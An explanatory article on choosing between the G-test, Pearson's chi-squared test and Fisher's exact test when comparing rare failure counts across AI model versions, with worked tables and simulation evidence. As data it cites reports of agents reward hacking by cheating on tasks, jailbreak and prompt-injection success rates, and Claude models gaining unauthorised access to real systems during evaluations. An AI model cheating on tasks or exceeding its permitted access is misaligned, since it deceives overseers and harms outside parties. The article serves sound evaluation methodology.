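# Comparing rare-failure counts across model versions: when the G-test, the chi-squared test and exact tests disagree

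## Failure counts, expected counts and three answers from one table

The G-test, Pearson's chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test are statistical tests for comparing how often an event happens in two or more groups. In AI safety evaluation, the groups are usually versions of a model (releases or checkpoints), and the event is a failure. A run is one scored attempt by the model at one task or prompt, and it counts as a failure if the model shows the unsafe behaviour that the evaluation is designed to detect.

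When failures are plentiful, the three tests almost always lead to the same conclusion. But safety evaluations often produce very few failures, say none in 1,000 runs of the old version and five in 1,000 runs of the new one, and the tests can then give p-values that differ several-fold. Whether a team concludes that the new version is worse could therefore depend on which test it happened to run.

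### From runs to a table

Those two results make a table with a row for each version and a column for each outcome:

| Version | Failures | Runs without failure | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Both | 5 | 1,995 | 2,000 |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two table, after its four inner entries, or cells. The number in each cell is its observed count, O.

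The new version failed more often in this sample, but its underlying failure rate, the share of failures over an unlimited number of runs, may not be higher. Even a version whose rate stayed the same could have three failures in one batch of 1,000 runs and one in the next.

All three tests start from the null hypothesis that the two versions share one failure rate. The hypothesis doesn't specify that rate, so the analyst usually estimates it from the pooled data as 5 failures in 2,000 runs, or 0.25%. Each cell then has an expected count, E, which is the average count it would have over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation if the null hypothesis were true. E is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of all runs. For each version, E is 0.25% of 1,000, or 2.5, for failures and 997.5 for runs without failure.

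A p-value is the probability of getting a table at least as far from expectation as the observed one, if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The significance level is the threshold below which a p-value counts as evidence of a difference. Analysts should choose it before they see the data, and most choose 0.05 by convention. If its p-values are accurate, a team that uses 0.05 accepts a false alarm in up to one in twenty comparisons between versions with the same failure rate. When failures are rare, however, the p-values may be inaccurate.

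### Two measures of discrepancy

"Far from expectation" needs a number. Karl Pearson proposed one in 1900, a sum over all cells:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Squaring makes a shortfall count as much as an excess. Dividing by E puts the gap in proportion, because the count of a rare event typically strays from its average by about the square root of that average. A gap of 2.5 is therefore sizeable where E is 2.5 and next to nothing where E is 997.5. On the running example:

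X² = 2.5²/2.5 + 2.5²/2.5 + 2.5²/997.5 + 2.5²/997.5 = 2.5 + 2.5 + 0.006 + 0.006 = 5.01

Practically all of it comes from the two failure cells.

The G statistic takes another route, through likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually observed. Compare two hypotheses. Under one, both versions fail at the pooled rate of 0.25%. Under the other, each version has whatever rate fits it best, which means 0% for the old version and 0.5% for the new. The observed table is about 32 times as probable under the separate rates as under the shared one. G is twice the natural logarithm of that ratio, and the algebra reduces it to another sum over cells:

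G = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

The empty cell contributes zero, since O ln(O/E) approaches zero as O does. The other three cells contribute 5 ln 2 = 3.466, 1,000 ln(1,000/997.5) = 2.503 and 995 ln(995/997.5) = −2.497. These sum to 3.472, and doubling the sum gives G = 6.94.

Separate failure rates always fit the data at least as well as a shared rate, so a likelihood ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show that the rates differ. Similarly, X² is above zero unless every cell matches its expected count exactly. Both statistics have to be compared with the values that chance would produce if the versions shared one rate.

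### The chi-squared approximation

We judge a value of X² or G against the distribution of values that statistic would take if the null hypothesis were true. When counts are large, the gaps between observed and expected counts roughly follow the normal bell curve, and X² and G roughly follow the chi-squared distribution, a smooth curve whose shape depends only on the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of cells that can still vary once the row and column totals are known. A two-by-two table has one, because the new version's failure count and the totals determine the other three cells.

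With one degree of freedom, 5% of the area under the chi-squared curve lies beyond 3.84 and 1% beyond 6.63. Reading a p-value from this curve is called the chi-squared approximation, and both the G-test and Pearson's test rely on it.

Fisher's exact test does without the curve: it takes the total of five failures as fixed and computes the probability of each way of dividing them between the versions. Direct calculation gives these results for the running example, each of them two-sided, so that a difference in either direction counts:

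| Test | Statistic | p-value | Below 0.05? | Below 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-test | G = 6.94 | 0.008 | yes | yes |
| Pearson's chi-squared test | X² = 5.01 | 0.025 | yes | no |
| Fisher's exact test | – | 0.062 | no | no |

The largest p-value is more than seven times the smallest. The tests also disagree at counts other than five failures. If the old version has no failures in 1,000 runs, the G-test's p-value falls below 0.05 once the new version has three failures. The p-value from Pearson's test crosses that threshold at four failures, and the one from Fisher's test at six.

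More runs without more failures don't help either. If each version had run a million times, with the same 0 and 5 failures, none of the three p-values would change by as much as 0.001. When failures are rare and both versions have the same number of runs, the p-values depend almost entirely on the failure counts.

### Why a handful of tables cannot follow a curve

If the total is fixed at five failures, only six tables are possible, because the new version can have anywhere from zero to five of them. Both versions have 1,000 runs, so mirror-image tables give the same X², and X² can take only three values.

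| How the five failures divide | Probability | X² | True probability of an X² this large or larger | Probability from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0, either way round | 0.062 | 5.01 | 0.062 | 0.025 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.312 | 1.80 | 0.374 | 0.179 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.626 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.654 |

The true probability falls in three steps, while the curve falls continuously and gives less than half the true probability at the step that matters. The curve also has 2.5% of its area above 5.01, a value that no division of five failures can exceed.

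The total of five failures was not fixed in advance, and another pair of batches might have produced three or nine. Allowing the total to vary makes the steps finer, but not smooth. If both versions have a true failure rate of 0.25%, each fails between zero and seven times in more than 99% of batches, so 64 tables account for about 99% of the probability. With hundreds of failures, there would be so many possible tables, each with so small a share of the probability, that the curve would pass close to every step. A common textbook rule is to use the curve only when every cell has an expected count of at least 5, and the expected failure counts in the running example are 2.5.

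The name of a test thus bundles together two separate choices. One is the statistic, which measures how far a table is from expectation. The other is the distribution that turns the statistic into a p-value. They come apart easily, since nothing stops an analyst from computing X² or G and then taking its p-value from the exact probabilities above:

| Statistic | p-value from the chi-squared curve | p-value from exact probabilities, total held at five |
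|---|---|---|
| X² | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| G | 0.008 | 0.062 |

The exact p-values in the right-hand column are the same for G and X². G is 6.94, 1.93 and 0.20 on the three divisions, so it ranks them in the same order as X², and an exact p-value depends only on that order. The gap between 0.008 and 0.025 therefore comes from comparing two different statistics with the same chi-squared curve. The gap between either of those p-values and 0.062 comes from replacing the curve with an exact calculation that holds the total fixed.

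People run these two choices together all the time, helped by textbooks that write χ² for both the statistic and the curve. "The chi-squared test breaks down on small counts" is a complaint about the curve, and it applies to the G-test as well. An argument that G is the better measure of discrepancy may be perfectly sound and still lend no support to the figure of 0.008. (The neat agreement in the right-hand column is partly luck. With more than two versions, or with unequal numbers of runs, X² and G can rank tables differently, and then the statistic matters even when the probabilities are exact.)

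### Low counts in published evaluations

Rates low enough to raise the problem are easy to find in 2026. In December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests of AI models. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, meaning how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The mean rate over 25 scenarios was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker's front page doesn't list run totals beside these rates or name a significance test.

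We can't tell whether failure rates of 0.8% and 1.1% differ by more than chance without knowing the number of runs. For example, with 1,000 runs per model, these rates would mean 8 and 11 failures, giving an X² of 0.48 and a p-value of 0.49. With 10,000 runs per model, they would mean 80 and 110 failures, and the p-value would be 0.029.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch, describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It gives a confidence interval for only one rate, the 4.1% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the top is more than six times the bottom. Small counts produce intervals this wide, though differences between scenarios can widen them too. The older Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, well above that interval.

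A low failure rate can still produce a large count. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, and the one in November 2026 recorded 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts. The hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, was broken in 0.3% of attempts. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 26 models, that is about 660 breaks, enough for the chi-squared curve to be a good approximation as long as the attempts were independent.

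System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a new model to describe its testing, contain many comparisons between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports in its executive summary that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on election integrity, but "within the margin of error". This is a statistical claim, but the sentence identifies neither a test nor a significance level. The summary also reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards). This amounts to a failure count of zero, and its meaning depends heavily on how many attempts were made.

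An earlier card has numbers closer to the running example. In a commentary on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Digital Applied (2026) highlights the results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while it works. On coding tasks, the attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If those percentages are shares of attempts, an average scenario had 0.8 failures for Fable 5 and 4.2 for Opus 4.8. The expected count is then 2.5 for each model, as in the running example. Pooling the scenarios would raise the counts, but finding out which scenario got worse would still mean comparing only a handful of failures.

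Sometimes the number of runs is also small. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts, or 23 runs per model and prompt. Under the strictest warning against cheating, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, while the other 14 had no cheated passes in their 23 runs. If one model had 0 cheated passes in 23 runs and another had 5, the p-value would be 0.006 from the G-test, 0.018 from Pearson's test and 0.049 from Fisher's. The spread is about as wide as before, but this time all three p-values are below 0.05.

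Serious incidents are at the other extreme, because a developer may have millions of transcripts and almost no failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic then found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review, which found the same four cases and no others as severe. The rate is one in 47,000 for the first scan and about one in 120 million for the wider search. It depends almost entirely on which transcripts count as runs in which the failure could have happened.

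The failure count is three or four whichever denominator is used. If two versions each had half of the 481 million transcripts and all four incidents came from one of them, the G-test would give a p-value of about 0.019, Pearson's chi-squared test 0.046 and Fisher's exact test 0.125.

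## The case for the G-test

In the running example, where one version fails in none of its 1,000 runs and the other fails in five, the G-test gives the smallest p-value of the three tests, 0.008. Relying on that figure requires a good reason to trust it, and the test's defenders have several. G directly measures how much better two failure rates explain the counts than one does, which is what a team wants to know. In some settings, its p-values are also far more accurate than those from Pearson's chi-squared test, though a comparison of two versions with a few failures each only partly resembles those settings.

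### From a ratio of likelihoods to G

Suppose the old version has k₁ failures in n₁ runs and the new version has k₂ in n₂. If runs are independent and a version fails at rate p, the probability of k failures in n runs is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ times the number of ways to arrange k failures among n runs. The likelihood of the whole table is the product of the two versions' probabilities.

Under a shared rate, the likelihood is highest at the pooled rate, p = (k₁ + k₂)/(n₁ + n₂). Under separate rates, it is highest at each version's own rate, p₁ = k₁/n₁ and p₂ = k₂/n₂. Now divide the best likelihood with separate rates by the best likelihood with a shared one. The numbers of arrangements cancel, because they don't depend on the rates, and the logarithm of what remains is a sum:

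ln(ratio) = k₁ ln(p₁/p) + (n₁ − k₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p)] + k₂ ln(p₂/p) + (n₂ − k₂) ln[(1 − p₂)/(1 − p)]

Each term belongs to one cell of the table. In the first term, k₁ is the observed count of old-version failures. Multiplying the top and bottom of p₁/p by n₁ gives k₁/(n₁p), which is the observed count divided by the expected count, O/E. The same step works for the other three terms, so the logarithm is Σ O ln(O/E), and G is twice that.

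Doubling the drop in log-likelihood makes it roughly follow a chi-squared distribution when failures are plentiful. In that case, a plot of the log-likelihood of one version's data against its possible failure rates is close to a parabola near its peak. The peak shifts from one batch of runs to the next, roughly following a bell curve whose width depends on how sharply the parabola bends. When the true rate is z standard deviations from the peak, the log-likelihood there is z²/2 below its maximum. Doubling this drop gives z², which roughly follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom because z roughly follows a standard bell curve. Requiring two versions to share a rate produces one drop of this kind. Oliveira, Pereira and colleagues (2016), in *The Likelihood Ratio Test and Full Bayesian Significance Test*, give the general rule that the degrees of freedom equal the number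 of free rates without the null hypothesis minus the number under it, here 2 − 1 = 1.

All of this depends on the log-likelihood being roughly a parabola near its peak, which it isn't for a version with no failures. The best-fitting rate for that version is zero, the lowest possible value, and the log-likelihood, 1,000 ln(1 − p), falls from there in almost a straight line. So the usual theory doesn't establish that G's p-value is accurate for tables like the running example, and any evidence that it is must come from elsewhere.

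### Three claimed advantages

The textbook *Biometry* did much to popularise the test. In the first edition (1969), Robert Sokal and F. James Rohlf wrote that they were inclined to drop chi-squared tests and teach only G, which they considered better in theory and easier to compute. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (Harremoës, 2014) traces the growing use of G to the 1981 edition. In the 1995 edition, Sokal and Rohlf still credited G with theoretical advantages and simpler computation, but ease of computation hardly matters now that software calculates both statistics.

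Defenders of the G-test stress its likelihood basis more than its other theoretical advantages. Cahusac (2024), in *Likelihood Ratio Test and the Evidential Approach for 2 × 2 Tables*, overstates the case by claiming that the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives G the highest power of any competing test. The lemma covers a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, such as a failure rate of exactly 0.1% against exactly 0.5%. Anyone comparing two model versions has to estimate the rates from the data, and the lemma doesn't establish which test is best in that case.

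Additivity is a more solid advantage. Suppose a team tests a third version, also in 1,000 runs, and finds 10 failures. It can compare all three versions at once. It can also split the question in two, first comparing the old version with the second, then pooling those two and comparing them with the third. Direct calculation gives:

| Comparison | G | X² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 against 5 failures | 6.94 | 5.01 |
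| 5 in 2,000 runs against 10 in 1,000 | 6.97 | 7.54 |
| Sum of the two comparisons | 13.91 | 12.55 |
| All three versions at once | 13.91 | 10.05 |

The pieces of G add up exactly to the overall G, while the pieces of X² add up to a quarter more than the overall X². The team can therefore use G to say how much of the overall discrepancy arose at each step. This is convenient for anyone following a long series of checkpoints, but it doesn't make the p-value for each piece any more accurate.

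Another argument for the G-test is its greater Bahadur efficiency. Suppose a new version really is worse and a team wants a fixed chance, say 80%, of detecting this. As the team lowers the significance level from 0.05 to one in a million and beyond, every test needs more runs, and the test whose requirement grows most slowly has the greatest Bahadur efficiency. Harremoës and Tusnády (2012), in *Information Divergence is more χ²-distributed than the χ²-statistics*, cite a 1985 proof that G beats X² by this measure. They also point out that the result holds only in the limit of large samples and is hard to apply to any particular sample. The two statistics tie on Pitman efficiency, which keeps the significance level fixed while the true difference shrinks, and which is the measure that suits ordinary significance levels. A decision at the 0.05 level based on five failures is far from the large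 samples and strict significance levels that Bahadur efficiency assumes. The theory also judges each statistic by its true distribution, so it doesn't show that a p-value read from the chi-squared curve is accurate.

### Dunning's word pairs

The best-known practical demonstration comes from linguistics, where rare events are just as hard to avoid. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, noted that words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of typical English newswire text. Dunning searched 31,777 words of financial text from the Union Bank of Switzerland for pairs of words that appeared side by side more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Each pair gave a two-by-two table, and Dunning ranked the pairs separately by G and by X².

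The top pairs on the G list, "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water", made sense. The X² list began with "natel c", which occurred three times. The next 17 pairs, including "poultry farms" and "window frames", occurred only once each. All 18 had an X² of 31,777, the number of words in the text.

That figure comes from dividing by a very small expected count, E. If two words each occur once in the text, E for the pair is 1/31,777. If they occur together once, the numerator of X² is almost 1, and dividing by E gives 31,777. "The swiss", which occurred 110 times, gets an X² of only 525. G uses the logarithm of O/E, so the one-off pair gets about 22.7 by direct calculation, compared with 270.7 for "the swiss".

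G is clearly the better guide here, but its p-value is still wrong. With each word's total held fixed, the probability that two words that each occur once appear together by chance is 1 in 31,777, or 0.00003. For a G of 22.7, the chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of about 0.000002, roughly 17 times too small. For an X² of 31,777, it gives a decimal with some 6,900 zeros after the point. Dunning used the statistics to rank pairs and said that this wasn't a test of independence, since words in a text are never independent. A ranking can still be good when p-values are off by a factor of 17, as long as the statistic measures discrepancy well, but an error that large could change a decision about releasing a model.

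Dunning checked the chi-squared approximation directly by simulating a sample of 100 and a sample of 10,000, with an event rate of 0.01 in both. The distribution of G stayed close to the chi-squared curve down to probabilities of about one in a million, while X² departed from it badly. The expected count is 1 in the small sample and 100 in the large one, so the large sample gives quite a good estimate of the shared rate. This design resembles a quick check of a new checkpoint against a long record of the old one. In the running example, neither version has enough failures to give a good estimate.

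Dunning suggested that measures based on Fisher's exact method might be even more satisfactory than G. Moore's *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* cites data from Pedersen and colleagues (1996) in which G's significance values for rare word pairs differed substantially from those of Fisher's exact test. Moore also explains that G can be a sensible measure of association even if its p-values are poor, because G divided by twice the sample size equals the mutual information of the two words, meaning how much the presence of one reveals about the presence of the other.

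### When the expected count is known in advance

Harremoës and Tusnády supply the strongest mathematical evidence for G's p-values. They first drew quantile plots for 51 trials with equal chances of success and failure. These plots set each percentile of a statistic's true distribution against the same percentile of the chi-squared distribution, so a perfect match lies on the diagonal. Because counts are whole numbers, the plot is a staircase, and the best possible result is for the diagonal to cross every step near its middle. G's plot looked almost exactly like that, while the plot for X² drifted away from the diagonal at the small significance levels that tests use.

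The pattern seen with fair coins broke down for very lopsided probabilities, such as those of rare failures. The paper recovered it by taking the square root of G and giving it a minus sign when the count is below expectation. This signed version separates excesses from shortfalls and should follow the bell curve. Under the paper's intersection property, the probability read from the bell curve for an excess always lies between the true probability of a count larger than the one observed and the true probability of a count at least that large. For a shortfall, it lies between the true probability of a smaller count and that of a count at least as small. The paper conjectured the property for binomial and Poisson counts, and proved it for Poisson counts, which describe rare events over many runs. Harremoës reports that Serov and Zubkov later proved the binomial case.

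To see what the property offers, suppose long experience has established that 1,000 runs produce 2.5 failures on average. Direct calculation with Poisson counts gives these one-sided probabilities:

| Failures observed | More extreme count | Bell curve, from G | Bell curve, from X² | Count at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.057 | 0.082 |

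For seven failures, G's p-value falls between the two true probabilities, while the p-value from Pearson's X² is below both. For zero failures, the guarantee is weak because no count can be lower than zero, which makes the lower bound 0. G's p-value meets the guarantee even though it is one-sixth of the exact one-sided p-value of 0.082, and Pearson's is much closer to the exact value. The guarantee also implies that G's one-sided p-value is always below the exact one, because the exact p-value is the upper bound.

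The proof requires an expected count that is specified in advance, not estimated from the data under test. A team comparing two model versions usually has no such number, so it estimates the 2.5 from the same five failures it is trying to explain. Harremoës and Tusnády write that when a test involves estimated quantities, G may approach the chi-squared distribution more slowly than X² does, and that it was not yet clear to them how this relates to their own results.

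Two years later Harremoës extended the work to two-by-two tables with estimated expected counts. Numerical checks confirmed the intersection property in every case he considered relevant to testing, though there was still no general proof. In the running example, however, the property constrains G only loosely. Given five failures in total, the new version can't have more than five, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is Fisher's one-sided p-value, 0.031. G's one-sided value of 0.004 lies between these bounds, but so would any other value below 0.031.

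Oliveira and colleagues handled estimated rates differently, by listing every possible table for a given number of observations. With 30 or 100 observations per group, they found that G's p-values from the chi-squared curve were close to those from their own exact benchmark, and they recommend the G-test for small samples. However, their benchmark averages over all possible shared rates from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of it, and the result is little guide to failures that occur once in 400 runs. They also simulated power with 10 observations per group and found the G-test the most powerful, followed by Pearson's test and then Fisher's. But a test that gives significant results more readily will look more powerful in any such comparison. The ranking counts in G's favour only if its false-alarm rate is no higher than the others', and there is evidence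 that its rate is higher in sparse tables.

### A result on either side of 0.05

Cahusac gives an example that could easily have come from a model evaluation. In an imaginary medical trial, 3 of 1,000 treated patients die and 10 of 1,000 patients on placebo:

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| G-test | G = 4.00 | 0.045 |
| Pearson's chi-squared test | X² = 3.79 | 0.051 |
| Fisher's exact test (direct calculation) | – | 0.09 |

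Cahusac tells readers to use the G-test result, and so to declare a difference. He bases this on what the two statistics test, not on 0.045 being closer to the true probability. Following the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, he holds that G tests whether the proportions are equal, while X² tests whether the counts vary more or less than they should. On this view, X² is suited to spotting data that look too good to be true but should not be used to compare death rates. Cahusac also draws on an argument about the series that links G to X², which he thinks rules out Pearson's statistic when a cell is empty or holds more than twice its expected count.

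The distinction between proportions and variance is hard to accept for a two-by-two table, where X² is exactly the squared difference between the two proportions divided by the estimated variance of that difference. With 3 and 10 deaths, the difference is 0.7 percentage points and its standard error is 0.36 points. The ratio is 1.95, and its square is 3.79. It's hard to see this as anything but a test of whether the proportions are equal. Even if G were the only legitimate statistic, using the chi-squared curve to get the p-value of 0.045 would be a separate choice. Cahusac's own paper concedes that exact tests which don't hold the total fixed are almost certainly the best ones for two-by-two tables.

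The same gap appears in an article about Cahusac's work in the magazine Research Features. In its example, 25 people tasted mince pies. Four of the five who had pies with suet liked them, compared with six of the 20 who had pies without. The article rules out Pearson's test because half of the expected counts are below 5, but keeps the G-test, which uses the same expected counts and the same chi-squared distribution. The p-values were 0.040 for the G-test, 0.041 for Pearson's test and 0.121 for Fisher's.

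Cahusac prefers to drop p-values and report the log-likelihood ratio, which is half of G. On his scale, 2 is moderate evidence, 3 is strong and 4 is extremely strong. This avoids relying on the chi-squared curve. The running example scores 3.47, between strong and extremely strong. Yet if two identical versions have five failures between them, all five will come from the same version about once in 16 times, and the score will then be 3.47. The scale doesn't correct for the fact that separate failure rates always fit the data at least as well as a single shared rate.

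### Does G avoid the small-sample error?

Hoey (2012), in *The Two-Way Likelihood Ratio (G) Test and Comparison to Two-Way χ² Test*, makes the boldest claim for the test, which is that Pearson's test can go wrong when data are scarce and G doesn't have this problem. He argues that X² approximates G well when observed and expected counts are close, and less well as they move apart. The algebra is right, and it shows that X² can be a poor approximation to G. But a p-value also requires approximating the distribution of G by the chi-squared distribution, and the algebra doesn't show how accurate that second approximation is.

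In the running example, the chi-squared curve gives G a p-value of 0.008, far below the exact 0.062. Some statisticians object that the exact figure holds the total at five failures. If the total can vary and both versions really fail at 0.25%, the probability of a G of 6.94 or more is about 0.018, still more than twice the curve's p-value. So the G-test does make a small-sample error, and here it errs towards reporting a difference.

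Hoey finds it unclear why one would read G from the chi-squared curve at all. His shortcut is instead to reject the null hypothesis if G is more than twice the degrees of freedom, which he equates roughly with p < 0.05. For two versions, the threshold is a G of 2, where the curve gives a p-value of 0.16. Two failures against none give a G of 2.77, so the rule would reject the null hypothesis, even though two failures shared between identical versions would both fall on the same version half the time.

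## The case for Pearson's chi-squared test

On the running example, Pearson's p-value of 0.025 is nearer the mark than the G-test's 0.008. If both versions really fail at 0.25% and the total number of failures can vary, direct calculation puts the true probability of an X² of 5.01 or more at about 0.020. Pearson's p-value therefore errs slightly towards caution, while the G-test's is less than half the true probability for G. (Beside Fisher's 0.062, both are too small.)

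Agresti (2007) describes the same pattern in the textbook *An Introduction to Categorical Data Analysis*. The distribution of X² approaches the chi-squared curve faster than that of G as the sample grows, and X² tends to be valid in sparser tables. The curve often approximates the distribution of G poorly when some expected counts are below about 5. The approximation can be decent for X² with some expected counts as low as 1, provided the table has many rows or columns.

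### Simulations with 3 to 1,000 cells

Much of the evidence comes from Koehler and Larntz's *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, a 1978 technical report whose journal version appeared in 1980. They studied the simplest kind of table, a single row of cells with probabilities fixed in advance under the null hypothesis. The rows had between 3 and 1,000 cells, with average expected counts from 0.25 to 5. For each combination of size and null hypothesis, they simulated 2,500 tables under the null, computed both statistics for each table, and counted how often each statistic was significant.

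When all cells had the same expected count, Pearson's X² did well even when that count was 0.25. Koehler and Larntz required only that k ≥ 3, n ≥ 10 and n² ≥ 10k, where k is the number of cells and n is the number of observations.

The G-test rejected a true null hypothesis too often when expected counts were between 1 and 5, especially near 2. At an expected count of 5, which satisfies the usual textbook rule, a nominal 5% test on 100 cells still rejected 12.6% of the time. With 1,000 cells and an expected count of 1, it rejected 98% of the time. Below an expected count of about 0.5, the test rejected too rarely. With 100 cells and an expected count of 0.5, the 5% test rejected only 0.24% of the time.

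Agresti and Yang (1987), in *An empirical investigation of some effects of sparseness in contingency tables*, found much the same in tables with several rows, where the analyst has to estimate the expected counts from the data. They simulated 5,000 tables per condition. These are some of their rejection rates for a nominal 5% test when the null hypothesis was true:

| Table | Observations | Average per cell | G | X² |
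|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 | 50 | 8.3 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| 6 × 6 | 100 | 2.8 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 × 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.0% | 3.6% |

The smallest of the four tables is the closest in shape to a comparison of two versions, and the two tests barely differ on it. But it's also the only one that isn't sparse, so it's weak evidence of how the tests compare when there are only five failures.

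### What an empty cell adds

Koehler and Larntz trace much of the difference to cells with very small observed counts, an effect that Larntz had described in a 1978 paper for expected counts between 2 and 5. In the running example, the old version had no failures where 2.5 were expected, so it had 2.5 more runs without failure than expected. The empty failure cell adds nothing to G, but the excess in the other cell adds about 5. The same row adds only 2.5 to X².

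More generally, we can treat the failures of each version as a Poisson count. A version with O failures, where E were expected, then adds (O − E)²/E to X² and 2[O ln(O/E) − (O − E)] to G. With no failures, the first expression is E and the second is 2E. Direct calculation for an expected count of 2.5 gives:

| Failures | Added to X² | Added to G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
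| 2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.93 |

G gives less weight than X² to counts above their expected values and more weight to counts below them. The difference is by far the largest for an empty cell. If two versions have equal numbers of runs and one has no failures, X² is roughly the other version's failure count, and G is about 1.39 times that.

This also explains why the G-test performs so badly when expected counts are near 2. About 14% of cells with that expected count are empty, and each empty cell adds 4 to G. At an expected count of 5, an empty cell adds 10, but fewer than 1% of cells are empty. At 0.25, most cells are empty, but each adds only 0.5, so G seldom exceeds its threshold.

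The averages show the same thing. The chi-squared curve with one degree of freedom has a mean of 1. When each way of dividing five failures between the two versions is weighted by its probability, X² averages 1.0005 and G averages 1.16. A statistic that is 16% too large on average will produce too many small p-values. In a table with many cells, the total excess grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the spread of the chi-squared curve grows only with the square root of that number. This is why G-tests can reject a true null hypothesis 98% of the time in a table with 1,000 cells, and why the error should be smaller with two versions.

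### From many cells to two versions

The simulations are relevant to comparing model versions. If the versions have the same number of runs and share one low failure rate, then for a fixed total number of failures, each failure is about equally likely to come from any of them. The failure counts then behave like Koehler and Larntz's row of equally probable cells, with one cell per version.

A team comparing ten checkpoints with ten failures among them just meets their conditions for X². By direct calculation, a nominal 5% Pearson test then gives a false alarm 3.9% of the time. The G-test has the same rate here, since in a table this small it exceeds 5% only when the expected count is slightly higher. With three versions and nine failures, the false alarm rate is 5.0% for Pearson's test and 8.9% for the G-test. The difference comes entirely from tables in which the failures divide into 5,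 4 and 0. These have an X² of 4.67, which is below the threshold of 5.99, and a G of 7.41, which is above it.

Pearson's 5.0% is partly luck, though. About half of it comes from the 6, 3, 0 split, whose X² of 6.0 barely exceeds the threshold. If that value were just below the threshold, the rate would be 2.5%.

With two versions there are only two cells, fewer than in any of Koehler and Larntz's tables, and this kind of luck matters even more. *The problem with small numbers*, a page of an online handbook of biological statistics, describes 11 people with a torn knee ligament, 9 of whom tore the right one and 2 the left. The p-value is 0.028 from the G-test, 0.035 from Pearson's test and 0.065 from an exact test. Eleven failures split 9 to 2 between two versions with equal runs would give nearly the same p-values. Pearson's p-value is slightly closer to the exact one than the G-test's is,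 but both are below 0.05 and the exact one is above it.

Alenazi (2020), in *A Monte Carlo comparison of categorical tests of independence*, simulated two-by-two tables with samples of up to 1,000. Pearson's test kept its false-alarm rate acceptably close to 5% at all eight sample sizes, and the G-test did so at six. In tables with three to five categories per variable, Pearson's test met that standard in all 25 cases and the G-test in only one. Alenazi concludes that the textbook warnings about small expected counts have little validity. That goes too far for safety evaluations, because both outcomes in the simulated two-by-two tables were equally common. Even 50 observations therefore gave an average of 12.5 per cell, whereas 2,000 runs split evenly between two model versions, with a failure rate of 0.25%, give an average of only 2.5 failures per version.

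The simulations are therefore good evidence that X² is safer than G when the p-value is read from the chi-squared curve. They don't show how safe it is with two versions and five failures.

### Very small and very unequal expected counts

Koehler and Larntz also found that X² can fail when the null hypothesis puts most of the probability in one cell and spreads the rest thinly over the others. The mean of X² still matches that of the chi-squared distribution, but its variance can be far larger because X² divides by tiny expected counts. The Pearson test then rejects too often. The same division puts one-off word pairs at the top of Dunning's X² list. *Chi-square and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance* (2011) identifies the same problem with dividing by values near zero, and proposes omitting the division and calculating the significance by computer.

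Agresti gives a table of this sort, from a study of drinking in pregnancy and malformations in 32,574 babies. With five levels of drinking, X² was 12.1 (p = 0.02) and G was 6.2 (p = 0.19). By direct calculation, 7.3 of that 12.1 comes from one baby with a malformation, the only case among the 38 whose mothers had six or more drinks a day, where the expected count was 0.11.

Imagine that these were model runs, and that a team had tried a new checkpoint only 38 times and seen one failure, against 92 failures in 32,536 runs of older versions. Direct calculation gives:

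| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's chi-squared test | 0.007 |
| G-test | 0.10 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.10 |

Here the G-test's p-value is about right, while Pearson's is 15 times too small. This error doesn't occur when both versions have the same number of runs, because their expected counts are then equal. It can occur when a quick check compares a new checkpoint against a long record.

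For unequal expected counts, Koehler and Larntz preferred G, but they compared it with the normal distribution instead of the chi-squared distribution. To do this, they subtracted G's mean for a sparse table and divided by its standard deviation. This was generally the most accurate method they tried. Their criticism of the G-test therefore applies only to using G with the chi-squared distribution.

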